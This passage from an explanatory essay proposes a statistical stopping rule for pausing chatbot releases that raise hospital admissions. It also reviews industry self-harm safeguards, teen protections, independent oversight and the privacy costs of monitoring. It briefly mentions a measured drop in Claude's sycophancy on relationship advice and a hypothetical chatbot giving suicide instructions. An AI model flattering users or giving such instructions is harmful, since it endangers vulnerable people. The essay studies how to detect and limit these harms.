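The chance that a harmless version would reach a given count is the sum of these probabilities from that count upward. It is 5.2% for 28 admissions and 3.4% for 29. If the outside panel will accept false alarms in at most 5% of harmless releases, it should order a review at 29 admissions.

| Admissions that trigger a review | False alarm if the version is harmless | Chance of catching a 50% increase | Chance of catching a doubling |
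|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.7% | 84% | 99.6% |
| 29 | 3.4% | 60% | 97% |
| 33 | 0.5% | 32% | 88% |

The company can check the total every day without causing more false alarms, because the total never goes down. If the 29th admission comes early, the company doesn't have to wait for the end of the stage.

With a threshold of 29 admissions, the panel would miss a version that raised admissions by 50% 40% of the time. That version would harm about ten people in the first stage, but about 200 over the same length of time if all two million users had it. A second stage of 500,000 people would almost certainly reveal the increase, because there would be about 150 admissions instead of the expected 100. Lowering the threshold to 25 would catch more harmful releases in the first stage, but about one harmless release in six would also trigger a review.

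An alarm should stop the company from adding users while the panel investigates, but it doesn't prove that the version is harmful. If one release in ten doubled the risk and the others were harmless, about 76% of alarms would be real, compared with 22% if only one in a hundred doubled it. The panel would check for duplicate cases, read the transcripts it had permission to open, and see whether admissions were more common among people who used the new features most. It could then let the release continue, withdraw it, or order an intermediate measure, such as the temporary limit Microsoft put on the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after long ones went wrong.

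Some events should trigger action without any counting. If Wren gives one user instructions for suicide, the company should fix the fault at once.

The rule works only if the company finds most of the admissions. If it found half, a version that doubled the risk would produce about 20 recorded admissions, the same number that complete records would show for a harmless version, and would set off a review only 3.4% of the time. Missing so many injured users would make the company look safe. If the panel knew about the gap, it could lower the threshold to 16, but it would then catch a doubling 84% of the time, compared with 97% with complete records.

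The expected figure of 20 admissions may also be wrong. If Wren attracts people already at higher risk and the true figure is 25, a harmless version would trigger a review 24% of the time. Keeping 100,000 randomly chosen people on the old version would let the company measure the expected figure instead of estimating it. But admissions in that group would also vary by chance, so the company would detect a doubling only about 80% of the time.

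### What companies do now

No chatbot company has published a rule like this. They have mostly built safeguards for individual users. Anthropic uses a small AI model, called a classifier, to scan Claude.ai conversations for suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide, and shows a banner with helplines when it finds either. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, as of February 2026 Google's Gemini directed users to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation when a message seemed very likely to be about self-harm. Meta offered developers who build on its Llama models an optional filter for such content.

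OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional alert for adults. A user names a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so within an hour, and can send the contact a short notice that includes none of the chat. The design is thoughtful, but OpenAI has not reported how many alerts it sends or whether they help. The company could test the effect by inviting only a random half of users to name a contact.

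Companies try to estimate users' ages or keep minors out. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT moves users into its teenage version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. Parents with linked accounts can get alerts about self-harm and, since August, eating disorders. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be adults. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, and Meta said in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters.

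The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), from Common Sense Media, reports serious gaps in OpenAI's system, based on more than 4,000 prompts that outside testers sent before and after the launch. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating without setting off an alert. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

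OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts became active, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts on the night of a crisis may get no warning. The figure in the title of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) isn't a failure rate, because one alert could properly cover many prompts from the same account.

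OpenAI has published more figures than most companies, but readers can learn little from them about how users fare. The same Geo News article says that in nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or left within five minutes. Many would have left anyway, so the company would have to withhold the reminder from a random group to measure its effect.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced replies that broke its rules on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance by 65–80%, but warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones. Even perfectly comparable figures would measure only what ChatGPT writes, not whether its users end up in a hospital. Anthropic similarly found that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship advice, but acknowledges that how to measure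 good guidance is still an open question.

### Who should review the evidence

A company's own board can see all the records and stop a release within hours, but it is also responsible for the company's revenue. Paid auditors are more independent, but those who want next year's contract have a reason to be lenient. Regulators have the legal power to stop a product but often lack the data. Independent scientists can interpret the data but need a company's permission to see it.

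Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes one way of giving scientists access, which the company piloted with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only summaries and counts. Anthropic could check their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and advice on misuse, but couldn't block an unflattering finding. It removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the summaries it reviewed for each group.

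The terms are generous, but Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted. The pilot also didn't follow users over time, so a researcher could learn how many conversations mentioned loneliness but not whether anyone became lonelier. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one even where there is none.

Outside testers may have conflicts of interest too. The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, though it says it has full editorial independence. Stanford HAI and its co-signers suggest a designated evaluator, modeled on the US standards agency that tests companies' face recognition software. They also want testers to have access to the version the public uses, which can differ from the one companies offer developers.

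Drug trials offer a good model for the decision to stop. An independent committee of clinicians and statisticians reviews the results during the trial and can recommend ending it early. For chatbots, a regulator could appoint the committee and charge companies for its work. The committee could order a short pause when a count reached its threshold, and the regulator would decide on anything longer. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that experts have argued OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before products like this one are given the benefit of the doubt. A committee with its own access to the data could rely less on the company's assurances.

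### The privacy cost

To find people in danger, a company has to scan everyone's conversations. Users tell chatbots things they have never told anyone, often because they think no person will read them. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear being hospitalized against their will. If users expect an alert to reach their parents or the police, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, and the company will lose its chance to help them.

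Many alerts will concern people who would never have attempted suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. An alert may still get help to the others, but it could endanger a teenager who is distressed about a violent father. A company should therefore let teenagers name another adult to receive alerts where the law allows it.

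Summaries can protect privacy well. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in computing credits to identify users from the pilot's results, and they identified nobody. But Anthropic's system drops groups of conversations below a minimum size, which the company plans to raise substantially. This protects users with unusual problems but also hides the rare harms that monitoring is most needed to find.

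The stopping rule needs much less information. A health register could receive a list of the people in each group and return only the number of admissions, so nobody would have to read any conversations unless that number was alarming. The list would still be sensitive, and users should have to agree to its use.

### Withdrawing a product people are attached to

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend or partner, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though at ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

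Replika's users had been through something similar in February 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play shortly after Italy's data protection authority acted against the app over risks to minors. Many complained that their companions had become cold overnight, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources. In March, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. These reactions show that withdrawal can cause grief. But people who post in forums are probably among the most attached, and nobody counted how many users became ill.

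Withdrawing the product gradually may reduce the distress, but it leaves people exposed for longer. Suppose a version causes 20 additional hospital admissions among 100,000 users over three months. If the company phased it out evenly over four weeks, it would cause about three more admissions in that time. A gradual withdrawal would be better only if a sudden one would cause more than three additional admissions. Character.AI gradually withdrew open-ended chat from minors, limiting them to two hours a day and then less before ending it.

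A company could also argue that its users are too attached to the product for it ever to be withdrawn, and this argument would be stronger the more dependent the company had made them. It should therefore have to plan the withdrawal before release, when few people are attached. If the panel finds harm, the company can immediately stop new sign-ups, move existing users back to the old version and let them keep their conversations. It should also tell them why the chatbot has changed, so that they don't think they did something wrong.
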